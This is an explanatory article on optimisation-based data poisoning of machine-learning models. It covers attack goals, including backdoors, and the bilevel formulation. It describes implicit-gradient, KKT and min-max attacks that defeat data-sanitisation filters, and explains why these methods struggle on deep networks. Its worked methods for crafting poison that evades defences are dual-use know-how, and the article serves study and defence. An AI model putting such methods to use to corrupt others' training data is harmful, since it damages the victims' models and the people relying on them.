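# Feasibility of Optimisation-Based Data Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks

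## What is data poisoning, and what counts as a successful attack?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, and the party that trains on them, called the victim, ends up with a model that misbehaves. The model itself is also called the victim. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generates signatures of computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

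The way people build datasets gives attackers an opportunity to poison them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites web-scraped collections of about 9 million images and 233 million product records, far too many to vet. An attacker can send corrupted items directly to whoever assembles such a collection. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that an attacker can also leave them on the web for a harvesting program to pick up.

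Some poisoning attacks simply mislabel training examples or paste a pattern onto them. Optimisation-based poisoning instead treats the content of the poisoned examples as unknowns in a mathematical problem and computes the values that best serve the attacker. The strongest early methods did this for simple models whose training problem is convex, which is not the case for deep neural networks. In their 2022 survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues judged it still unclear whether poisoning could seriously lower a deep network's overall accuracy in practical settings.

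### Training as minimisation

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights, written together as w. For one training example z, such as an image with its label, the loss ℓ(z, w) measures how wrong the model is. The average over a dataset D is the training loss L(D, w), and training is a search for weights that make it small. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(D, w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and every step moves the weights a little way downhill:

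w ← w − η ∇L(D, w)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In deep learning, the victim normally starts from random weights and computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so two runs on identical data end at different weights.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent on the full dataset leaves the weights unchanged. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. With a single weight, it is one number, the curvature.

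A model with one weight, w, might have the loss (w − 3)². The slope of this loss is 2(w − 3), which is zero only at w = 3, and its curvature is 2 everywhere. The graph is bowl-shaped, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the bottom from any starting point. This loss is convex, and for every convex loss a stationary point (where the slope is zero) is also a lowest point. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard simple classifiers, have convex training losses.

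The loss (w² − 1)², by contrast, has slope 4w(w² − 1), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The curvature is 8 at the two outer points and −4 in the middle, so the graph has two valleys with a hump between them. Gradient descent from w = 0.5 ends at 1, and from w = −0.5 it ends at −1. This loss is nonconvex, like that of a deep network, which has millions of weights or more instead of one. Where training ends now depends on the starting point as well as the data, whereas in the bowl it depended only on the data. An attacker who controls only the data therefore has only partial control over the outcome.

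### What the attacker wants

Researchers sort poisoning attacks by their aim, which Cinà and colleagues illustrate with a street-sign classifier. An accuracy-lowering attack shifts the boundary between stop signs and speed limits so that the model misreads ordinary signs in general. Researchers also call this indiscriminate, untargeted or availability poisoning, and sometimes Huber poisoning, after a statistical model of contaminated samples. In a targeted attack, the model misreads one chosen stop sign, whose image the attacker does not alter, and reads the others normally. In a backdoor attack, the model misreads any stop sign that carries a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of inputs at the time of use as well as of training data.

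The measure of success depends on the attack's aim. An accuracy-lowering attack succeeds to the extent that it reduces accuracy on clean test data the attacker has not seen. For targeted attacks, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, count a success only when the model gives the chosen input the particular wrong label the attacker picked. A backdoor attack succeeds to the extent that the model assigns the attacker's label to inputs containing the trigger and still labels clean inputs correctly.

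### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The mildest assumption is that the attacker can only add examples to a clean dataset. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) adopts it because it fits the case where a victim collects data from several sources, some of them untrustworthy. Other work lets the attacker replace a fraction of the examples, which removes clean data as well as adding poisoned data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), for instance, lets the attacker change at most a fraction ε of the entries while keeping the dataset the same size.

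Other papers assume that the attacker can slightly perturb nearly every example. Cinà and colleagues consider this a very demanding assumption for data gathered from many contributors. It makes more sense when the "attacker" owns the data and wants to stop others from training on it, as in work on unlearnable examples. The victim in that setting has few or no untouched examples to learn from, so a large accuracy drop is weak evidence of what an attacker who controls 3% of a dataset could do.

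Papers also limit what a poisoned example may look like. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes bounded changes to existing examples from arbitrary replacement, where the new example need not resemble the old. In a clean-label attack, each poisoned example must have a label that a human would call correct. NIST treats this constraint as realistic when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, as when anti-virus software labels files that anyone can submit. In practice, researchers enforce it on images by limiting how much each pixel can change. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks presented as clean-label had produced visibly damaged images, including a cat distorted beyond recognition. Their benchmark limits the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

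Attacks also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most query the trained model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker without full knowledge usually trains a surrogate model, computes poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the target model.

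The meaning of "white-box" varies from paper to paper. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks* assumes that the attacker knows the weights at every step of training and that the order of the examples is fixed. Xu and colleagues give the attacker the data, architecture and training scheme, but test each attack on models trained from eight different random starts, which is harder for the attacker. Lu and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, also withhold the test data because victims often keep it private. White-box assumptions are generous, but they are useful because if an attack fails even with full knowledge, a less informed attacker using the same method should not expect better.

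### The attack as a bilevel problem

All of these attacks fit one mathematical form. Write D_train for the clean training data, D_p for the poison and D_val for clean validation data, which stand in for the test data that the attacker cannot see. An accuracy-lowering attacker who adds examples solves:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over the allowed choices of D_p,

subject to: w* minimises L(D_train ∪ D_p, w) over w.

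The attacker searches the allowed sets of poisoned data for the one that makes the victim perform as badly as possible on clean data, after the victim has trained as well as possible on the clean and poisoned data together. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation contains the victim's. Lu and colleagues describe it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds.

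A tiny case can be solved by hand. Suppose the model is a single number w and the loss on a data point z is (w − z)², so that training returns the average of the data. The clean data are 100 numbers with average 3, and the validation data have the same average. The attacker adds three copies of a number p. Training now returns

w* = (300 + 3p) / 103,

and p = 10 moves the result from 3 to about 3.20. Each unit added to p moves w* by 3/103, or about 0.029. The attacker therefore pushes p as far from 3 as the rules permit.

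The poison affects the attacker's objective only through w*, so the difficulty is knowing how w* responds to the poison. Here a formula gives the answer. A deep network has no such formula, and its loss may have many minima, so the attacker has to approximate what training will do. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) relaxes the inner condition, requiring only that w* be a stationary point of the loss on the mixed data, because a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum when the loss is nonconvex.

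A targeted attack changes only the outer line. Let x_t be the chosen input and y_adv the label the attacker wants for it:

minimise ℓ((x_t, y_adv), w*) over the allowed choices of D_p,

with w* defined exactly as before. The victim still trains in good faith on everything in the dataset; the attacker now wants the resulting model to find the wrong label natural for one input. Some versions add a second term, the loss on clean validation data, so that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact. For a backdoor, the attacker averages the loss over many inputs that carry the trigger.

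### Counting the poison

The poison budget ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean training examples. The share of the final dataset that is poisoned is slightly smaller:

λ = ε / (1 + ε).

An attacker who adds 1,500 images to 50,000 clean ones has a budget ε of 3%, and the poisoned fraction λ of the resulting training set is 1,500 out of 51,500, or 2.9%. The two numbers are close at small budgets, but at ε = 100%, where the attacker adds as many examples as the victim had, λ is only 50%. Unlearnable examples assume λ = 100%, which an attacker cannot reach by adding examples to clean data.

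Papers on attacks that replace training examples usually divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set instead. The 2.5% budget in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* is 1,000 poisoned images out of 40,000, which is 2.6% of the 39,000 that remain clean.

Two experiments that poison the same percentage of the training data are not necessarily comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the dataset size, and the success of the attacks they tested varied with no consistent trend. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew, with the poisoning ratio fixed at 3%. Results on a thousand training images are therefore a poor guide to results on fifty thousand, even at the same ε. The permitted size of each change also matters, because an attacker who can make the poison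 look like anything has far more options than one limited to changes of a few brightness levels.

### What a fair test requires

An attacker typically computes poison using a simulated victim model whose weights change alongside the poison. Damage to that model is weak evidence that the attack would work on a real victim, because the poison may be tuned to weights that no real victim will have. Lu and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the damage on a newly trained model. They train one model on clean data and record its accuracy, then craft the poison. Next, they train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, using the same procedure. The effect of the attack is the difference between the two accuracies. The procedures have to match, since a model trained for fewer steps may score lower because it has learned less.

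Deep networks are also harder to poison when the victim trains them from scratch. Many victims instead take a pretrained network, freeze most of it and train only a final linear layer on new data. With the usual losses, training that layer is again a convex problem, and the attacker can see in advance how the frozen layers will represent the poison. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, one attack succeeded in 85% of white-box trials on frozen networks but in only 2.33% of trials when the victim trained from scratch.

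The number of trials affects how precisely an attack's success rate can be measured. If an attack works half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 with a hundred. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a hundred trials per test with randomly drawn targets, while several earlier papers ran between ten and fifty, some with fixed pairs of classes. Xu and colleagues object that an average can still mislead, because it combines inputs that are easy to attack with harder ones.

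A feasible attack therefore has to meet several conditions, and a paper can look strong on one by being lenient on another. The effect has to be large enough to matter. For attacks that lower accuracy, a useful test is whether the loss of accuracy exceeds the fraction of data poisoned, which *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* describes as hard to achieve on deep models. An outsider has to be plausibly able to obtain the poisoning budget. The computation has to finish in a practical amount of time. Lu and colleagues timed one older method at 2,153 hours against a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The attacker also has to be able to get the knowledge the attack requires, or replace it with a surrogate.

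A successful attack must also work despite the victim's defences. Victims can filter out suspicious examples before training, or train in ways that limit the influence of any small group of examples. NIST observes that routine accuracy monitoring usually exposes attacks that lower accuracy, so the more such an attack lowers it, the easier the attack is to notice afterwards. A targeted attack on one input barely changes overall accuracy. The strongest defence is a certificate, a proof that a prediction or an accuracy level will hold under any poisoning within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has devised yet.

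## How are poisoned examples computed when the loss is convex?

To improve a poisoned example, an attacker needs to know how a small change to each of its pixels would affect the trained weights. When the training loss is convex and smooth, the attacker can train the model once and calculate these effects with a formula. Measuring them by retraining would take a separate run for each pixel, or 784 runs for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels.

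### Replacing training with an equation

Take one poisoned example z_p, with features x_p (the pixels, say) and a label y_p that stays fixed. Write z_i for the clean examples. At the trained weights w*, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

Σ ∇_w ℓ(z_i, w*) + ∇_w ℓ(z_p, w*) = 0.

The equation uses the sum of the losses instead of their average, but both have their minimum at the same weights. Because the loss is convex, the attacker can replace the inner problem with this equation.

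If x_p changes slightly, the second term changes too, and the weights have to shift until the total is zero again. Differentiating the equation with respect to x_p gives the size of that shift:

H (dw*/dx_p) + ∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w*) = 0,

and therefore

dw*/dx_p = −H⁻¹ ∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w*).

Here H is the Hessian of the whole training loss at w*, including the poisoned data. The matrix ∇_x∇_w ℓ contains the rates at which the poisoned example's gradient changes with each of the example's features. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply and a lot where it is nearly flat.

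The chain rule then gives the effect on the attacker's objective, the loss on clean validation data:

dL(D_val, w*)/dx_p = −∇_w L(D_val, w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w*).

This is a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to its training data. To lower accuracy, the attacker moves x_p a small step in this direction, brings it back within the permitted range if necessary, retrains the model and repeats. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the validation loss with the targeted loss and moves x_p against the gradient.

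With n training examples and p weights, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, according to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The same paper describes a standard way to avoid most of this work. The attacker needs only the vector s = H⁻¹ ∇_w L(D_val, w*), which solves the linear system H s = ∇_w L(D_val, w*). Iterative solvers can approximate s from products of H with vectors, without forming H itself, and the attacker can reuse s for every poisoned example.

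### An example by hand

Let the model be y = wx, with training loss ½ Σ(wx − y)² and two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both lie on the line y = x, so training on them gives w = 1. The attacker adds the point (1, −1). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w* = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 − 1) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 4/6.

The Hessian is a single number, H = Σx² = 6. In regression the label is a number that the attacker can vary smoothly, so the formula also works with y_p in place of x_p. The poisoned point's gradient is x_p(w x_p − y_p), which changes at the rate −x_p = −1 as y_p changes. Hence

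dw*/dy_p = −(1/6) × (−1) = 1/6.

Lowering the poisoned label from −1 to −3 should therefore lower w* by 2/6, to 1/3. Retraining gives the same value, (1 + 4 − 3)/6 = 1/3. The prediction is exact because w* is a linear function of the labels in least-squares regression.

Changing x_p is different because x_p also appears in the denominator. At (1, −1) the formula gives dw*/dx_p = −7/18, so increasing x_p from 1 to 2 should lower w* to about 0.28. Retraining actually gives 3/9, or about 0.33. The formula gives only the slope at the current point, so attackers take small steps and recalculate the slope after each one.

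### Attacks on support vector machines and regression

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with a margin on either side. Its hinge loss is zero for examples on the correct side and beyond the margin, and grows linearly for the rest. The examples beyond the margin on the correct side therefore have no effect on the trained model. The response formula holds only while no example enters or leaves this group, or moves between the other two groups (on the margin and inside it). The attack therefore takes small fixed steps and updates the classifier after each one. If the poisoned example itself has no effect on the model, its gradient is zero and the attack stalls.

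Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. The attacker copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label and optimised its pixels. In illustrative runs, adding one such image, a budget of 1%, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. During optimisation, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened to look more like a 1. When they averaged over repeated runs with more poison, the error grew steadily with the budget but varied a great deal, which they attributed to the small datasets.

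Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the method to a broad class of convex learners. Their attacker minimises the distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants, plus the size of the changes to the data. They replaced the training problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient equation to constrained problems, and differentiated those conditions.

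In one experiment, on 1,600 wines, the optimised attack made a support vector machine treat alcohol content as the only sign of quality. This took a change of 370 on the paper's measure, compared with 515 for a simple heuristic. In another, on 4,601 emails, the attack made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit" with a change of 232, compared with 390 for the heuristic.

Mei and Zhu's linear regression experiment used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The clean data show a warming trend, and the attacker altered the counts to flatten it. The best attack adjusted every year's count when the penalty for altering the data was based on squared changes, but altered only the last year's count, by a large amount, when the penalty was based on absolute changes. The attacker could alter any training example, which is much more power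 than adding a few, so the results are better evidence that the calculation works than that an outsider could carry out the attack.

### The attacker's own problem stays nonconvex

Convex training does not make the attacker's problem convex. In the regression example, fix the poisoned label at −1 and let x_p vary. Training then returns

w* = (5 − x_p) / (5 + x_p²).

Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the error on the two clean points, which means pushing w* as far from 1 as possible. Starting from x_p = 1, gradient ascent reaches x_p ≈ 10.5, where w* ≈ −0.05 and the model predicts almost zero for everything. Starting from x_p = −0.2, it stops at x_p ≈ −0.5, where w* ≈ 1.05, which does little harm. Both are local maxima of the attacker's objective, and the attacker cannot tell from the gradient that the second is a poor one.

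Mei and Zhu described their attack on support vector machines as a convex problem, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) report in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the pair later told them this was incorrect.

An attacker also cannot expect a general algorithm that always finds the best poison efficiently. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, as Mei and Zhu point out, so no known method solves all of them in time polynomial in their size. This is true even when both levels are linear. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) recasts one family of NP-hard poisoning problems as submodular maximisation, where each further choice brings diminishing returns and a greedy algorithm has a guaranteed level of performance.

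### Turning the attack into a zero-sum game

Steinhardt and his co-authors removed the bilevel structure for attacks that lower overall accuracy. The attacker wants a high loss on test data, while the victim minimises the loss on training data. If the dataset is large and the model does not overfit, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only increase that figure. The attacker can therefore aim to maximise the total training loss, which the victim minimises, making the problem a zero-sum game.

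For fixed weights, the most damaging choice is to put all the poison at the single permitted point with the highest loss. Swapping the order of the two players gives

minimise over w: L(D_train, w) + ε × (the largest ℓ(z, w) over permitted points z).

When ℓ is convex in w, so is this expression. An algorithm can minimise it by alternating between finding the worst point for the current weights and updating the weights. The worst points it collects form the attack. The minimum also bounds the damage of any attack in the game, so it can serve as an approximate certificate for the victim.

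Steinhardt and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines trained after a filter had removed outliers, which it identified using the true centre of each class. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. On two image datasets, one of the digits 1 and 7 and one of dogs and fish, the error stayed at or below 4% even with 30% poison. The reviews have 89,527 word-count features, many of them irrelevant, which leaves far more room for poison that passes the filter. Against the same filter, the older gradient method did worse than the new attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima.

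At small budgets, using total loss in place of clean loss can mislead the attacker. The victim may fail to fit the poison, so that the total loss is high while the loss on clean data, and hence on test data, stays low.

### Choosing the weights first

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, dealt with this problem by splitting the attack into two steps, a method they call the KKT attack. The attacker first finds target weights that would perform badly on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. One way is to train a model on the clean data together with some mislabelled test examples. The attacker then looks for poison that would lead the victim to those weights. For a convex loss, this means poison that makes the training gradient zero at those weights. The attack needs no inverse Hessian because the target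 weights stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the poison.

The same paper considers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression where the permitted points in each class form a convex set. It proves that any weights an attacker can produce by poisoning can also be produced with only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. The attacker then has two points to optimise instead of hundreds, and filters that search for isolated examples treat clusters of identical points as normal.

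Koh and his co-authors compared three attacks on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from Enron. The spam filter had an error of 3% without poisoning, and the attacks had a budget ε of 3%. The errors are each attack's lowest across five defences that filter out suspicious data, and the times are how long each attack took to reach an error of 17%.

| Attack | Method | Test error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
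| Influence | Implicit gradient from the formula above | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | Target weights, then poison to match | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Zero-sum game, restricted to poison that the target weights fit well | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

An increase of about 20 percentage points from 3% poison is a strong result, especially with filters in place. However, the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training set, the victim's training procedure and even the test set.

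The KKT attack has no guarantee about how much poison it takes to get close to the target model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar et al., 2020) presents a method that does. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, adds the point where this model's loss most exceeds the target model's, and repeats. Once this largest excess is near zero, the trained model's loss is at most slightly higher than the target's on every possible point. For the hinge loss, this means the two models' weights must also be close.

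Their theorem bounds the largest excess after T poisoned points by

[ L(target) − L(clean model) + R(T) ] / (γT),

where both losses are sums over the clean data and γ is a constant. R(T) is the regret, a measure from the theory of online learning of how much a sequence of decisions loses by comparison with the best fixed decision. For a convex loss with strongly convex regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a limit on how fast the loss can change, R(T) grows only like log T. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. It also shows that targets which fit the clean data badly require more poison.

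In tests without any defence, the method did well against small groups. One test used logistic regression on 15,682 records of people's incomes, and the clean model correctly classified everyone in a chosen low-income group. Adding 1,630 poisoned points, a budget of about 10%, reduced accuracy on that group to 0.5%. The KKT attack reduced it only to 95.8% with the same number of points. Suya and colleagues attribute the KKT attack's weaker result to its objective becoming highly nonconvex for logistic loss.

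Lowering overall accuracy sometimes took many more poisoned points. The attacker needed 5,458 points, or 42% of the size of the clean dataset, to reduce the accuracy of a support vector machine for the digits 1 and 7 from 98.9% to 90.2%. Suya and co-authors calculated that no attack could produce that model with fewer than about 3,850 points. On the dogs and fish, 32 points (1.8%) reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 89.8%. Even for convex models, whether an attack does damage out of proportion to its share of the data depends heavily on the dataset.

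### Poisoning without solving the bilevel problem

Attackers may not need any of these calculations to poison a linear classifier. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) proposed a heuristic that ignores the victim's training. The attacker estimates where examples of one class are most densely packed, places poison there and labels it as the other class. A linear boundary cannot fit both the poison and the genuine examples around it. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the victim's training set or weights.

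On pairs of MNIST digits with 400 training images, the heuristic did about as much damage as the bilevel attack of Biggio and colleagues, and more when regularisation was weak. It generated 100 poisoned images in 11 seconds instead of about two minutes. For logistic regression on small colour photographs of frogs and ships, the time fell from 4.7 hours to 9 seconds. Both timings are for a budget ε of 25% and victims without filters. At 3% poison and with filters in place, Koh and colleagues found that relabelling existing examples was much weaker than optimising their features, so the slower methods may still be worthwhile for an attacker who can add only a little poison.

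### Where the methods rely on convexity

The implicit-gradient formula treats w* as a function of the data, which requires the training loss to have a unique minimum. Convexity alone does not ensure this. For example, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 minimises the convex loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, note that in such cases the outer objective can have several values for the same data, or jump as the data change. A strongly convex loss, whose curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, avoids the problem. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ greater than zero, makes a convex loss strongly convex.

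The Hessian H must also be invertible. In the example with two weights, the loss is flat along the line of minima, so H has no inverse and the formula cannot be used. The same penalty fixes this by adding λ to the curvature in every direction. Even an invertible Hessian can be uninformative. The hinge loss is made of straight pieces, so its own curvature is zero almost everywhere and the resulting gradient is a poor guide to where to place the poison. Koh and his co-authors replaced the hinge loss with a smooth approximation when computing their influence attack.

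Regularisation makes the attacker's calculation better behaved, but the evidence on whether it protects the victim is mixed. On the Enron emails, attacks generally caused more error under stronger regularisation when the victim filtered out points far from their class centre. But on the small image datasets in *The Hammer and the Nut*, weakly regularised classifiers were more vulnerable.

The KKT attack also relies on convexity. It constructs poison that makes the gradient of the training loss zero at the target weights, and convexity guarantees that those weights then minimise the loss. Without convexity, a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. For example, (w² − 1)² has zero gradient at w = 0, but this point is a local maximum between two minima, and gradient descent would almost never end up there.

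Finally, the attacker can ignore how the victim trains, because if the minimum is unique and training converges, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the learning rate do not affect the result. Even when Koh and colleagues trained the victim with a single pass of gradient descent over the data instead of solving for the minimum exactly, all three attacks remained effective against four of the five filters. The fifth filter, which discards examples with high training loss, reduced the damage considerably.

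## Why does the convex method break down on deep networks?

Deep networks break three conditions that the implicit-gradient formula relies on. Their losses have many minima, their Hessians can have more than a hundred trillion entries, and their final weights depend on random choices throughout training.

### Many weights fit the same data

The earlier regression example becomes nonconvex when the product of two weights, uv, replaces the single weight w. The model y = uvx is a two-layer linear network: one layer multiplies the input by u, and the next multiplies the result by v. It can represent exactly the same lines as before. On the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the poisoned point (1, −1), the training loss is

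L(u, v) = 3(uv)² − 4uv + 3.

The loss is lowest wherever uv = 4/6, the value that w* had before. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (1, 2/3) and (2, 1/3). At every one of them the Hessian is

H = 6 (v, u)(v, u)ᵀ,

a matrix with 6v² and 6u² on the diagonal and 6uv in the other two places. Its determinant is 36u²v² − 36u²v² = 0, so it has no inverse. The loss curves upwards in the direction (v, u) but is flat in the direction (u, −v), where one weight grows, the other shrinks and the product barely changes.

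The data no longer determine a unique set of weights, so the weights that training reaches depend on where it starts. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so training from (1, 1) ends near (0.82, 0.82), while training from (2, 0) ends near (2.03, 0.33).

The attacker can still work out how the predictions respond to the poison. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the curvature in the curved directions and returns zero in the flat ones. When the poisoned label y_p changes, the poisoned point's gradient changes at the rate −(v, u), and therefore

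d(u, v)/dy_p = H⁺ (v, u) = (v, u) / [6(u² + v²)].

By the product rule, d(uv)/dy_p = (v² + u²) / [6(u² + v²)] = 1/6, the same as in the model with one weight. At (u, v) = (0.82, 0.82), each weight changes by 0.10 per unit of y_p. At (2.03, 0.33), u changes by 0.01 and v by 0.08, but uv changes by 1/6 per unit at both points.

A similar result holds for real networks under certain conditions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) studied how the final weights respond as one training example counts for gradually less in the loss. They proved that if training converges to a local minimum, and the example does not push the weights along the flat directions there, this response approaches the pseudo-inverse formula plus some movement in the flat directions. In their test on a small regression dataset, that movement barely affected the network's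 predictions. If training converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, they expect the response to grow without limit. The two-layer example has a saddle at u = v = 0, with curvatures of 4 and −4.

However, this example is unusually easy for the attacker because all its minima give the same predictions. *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in deep learning, minima with nearly identical training loss can perform very differently on validation data. A simple case is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on examples whose two features are always equal. Training determines only the sum of the weights, but the prediction for a new example with features (1, 0) is w₁, so different minima can give different predictions.

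Masiha and his co-authors show that a pseudo-inverse formula still holds for connected sets of minima if training selects the minimum that best serves the outer objective and that minimum is unique. That is a reasonable assumption for people tuning their own models, but a victim has no reason to choose the minimum an attacker prefers. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, instead select the solution reached by following the gradient downhill from a given starting point. They prove that implicit differentiation remains valid near local minima for losses whose stationary points keep their type as the data change. Otherwise, a small change in the data can turn a minimum into a saddle, and the selected solution can jump.

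A jump can also occur when every minimum survives. One example is the loss (w² − 1)² + cw, where the small number c represents the effect of the poison and training starts at w = 0. The slope there is c, so training increases w if c is negative and decreases it if c is positive. Changing c from −0.001 to 0.001 therefore moves the trained weight from about 1 to about −1. The implicit formula, which uses the curvature of 8 at the first minimum, predicts a shift of only 0.00025. That is how far the minimum near 1 moves, but training now ends at the minimum near −1.

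Training may also stop before it reaches any minimum. The derivation of the formula begins by setting the gradient to zero, but according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), modern networks typically end at weights where the gradient is not zero. Suppose the two-layer model starts from the clean solution u = v = 1 and stops at uv = 0.7, slightly short of the minimum at 0.667. The Hessian then has curvatures of 8.6 and −0.2. Inverting it turns a small push in the second direction into a movement five times as large with the wrong sign.

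A common remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part that can make the curvature negative, and to add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as a more robust substitute when training stops early. In the two-layer example it changes the predicted response from 1/6 to

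(u² + v²) / [6(u² + v²) + λ],

which is always too small. The substitute can also lose accuracy in practice. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) studies how a trained model responds to a change in one training label or target. On MNIST, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix reduced the R² of the predictions, the share of variation they explained, from 0.92 to 0.74.

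### The Hessian is too large to store

A linear classifier that distinguishes two kinds of digits in 28-by-28-pixel images has 785 weights, and its Hessian takes up about 2.5 megabytes. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up roughly 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it directly would take on the order of 10²¹ operations.

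As in the convex case, the attacker can instead solve H s = b, where b is the gradient of the validation loss, using only products of H with vectors. The product of H with any vector z is the rate at which the training gradient changes when the weights move along z:

H z ≈ [∇L(w + hz) − ∇L(w)] / h,

for a small number h. This takes two gradient calculations and a few vectors of 11 million numbers, at 44 megabytes each.

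The conjugate gradient method finds s from such products by minimising ½ sᵀH s − bᵀs, whose gradient is zero exactly when H s = b. It moves to the lowest point along one direction, then picks a new direction in which moving will not undo the earlier progress. Lu and colleagues note that each step takes time proportional to the number of weights.

This procedure assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction, so that the function is bowl-shaped. It sets the length of each move along a direction d by dividing by dᵀH d, the curvature along d. If this curvature is zero, the division fails. If it is negative, the function has no lowest point along d, and the move leads to the highest point. Either case can occur in nonconvex training. Damping can make all the curvatures positive, but only if λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative one, and a larger λ distorts the answer more.

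Size alone does not rule out the calculation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton approximation on language models with up to 52 billion weights. Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and measuring how the losses on different examples vary together. Their method also scales to billions of weights.

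Repeated training can be a larger burden for a poisoner. Many early attacks computed poisoned examples one at a time, which Lu and his co-authors say quickly becomes infeasible for deep models or large datasets. An attacker who updates each of 1,500 images 50 times and retrains after every update needs 75,000 training runs.

### The effect of the poison depends on the path

In convex training, the effect of the starting weights gradually fades. Take the one-weight regression model, which has H = 6, with a learning rate η of 0.1. At each step, the response of the weight to the poisoned label is 0.4 times its previous value plus 0.1. Starting from zero, the response goes to 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156, and approaches the 1/6 that the implicit formula gives. The effect of anything that happened early in training is multiplied by 0.4 at each later step.

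For a general model, differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

dw_{t+1}/dx_p = (I − ηH_t) dw_t/dx_p − η ∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w_t).

Here I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian at step t. With random batches, H_t depends on the current batch, and the last term appears only when that batch contains the poisoned example. Where the curvature is negative, the factor in brackets is larger than 1, so early differences grow. Near w = 0, the loss (w² − 1)² has a curvature of about −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, a tiny difference there grows by 4% per step, or about fiftyfold in 100 steps.

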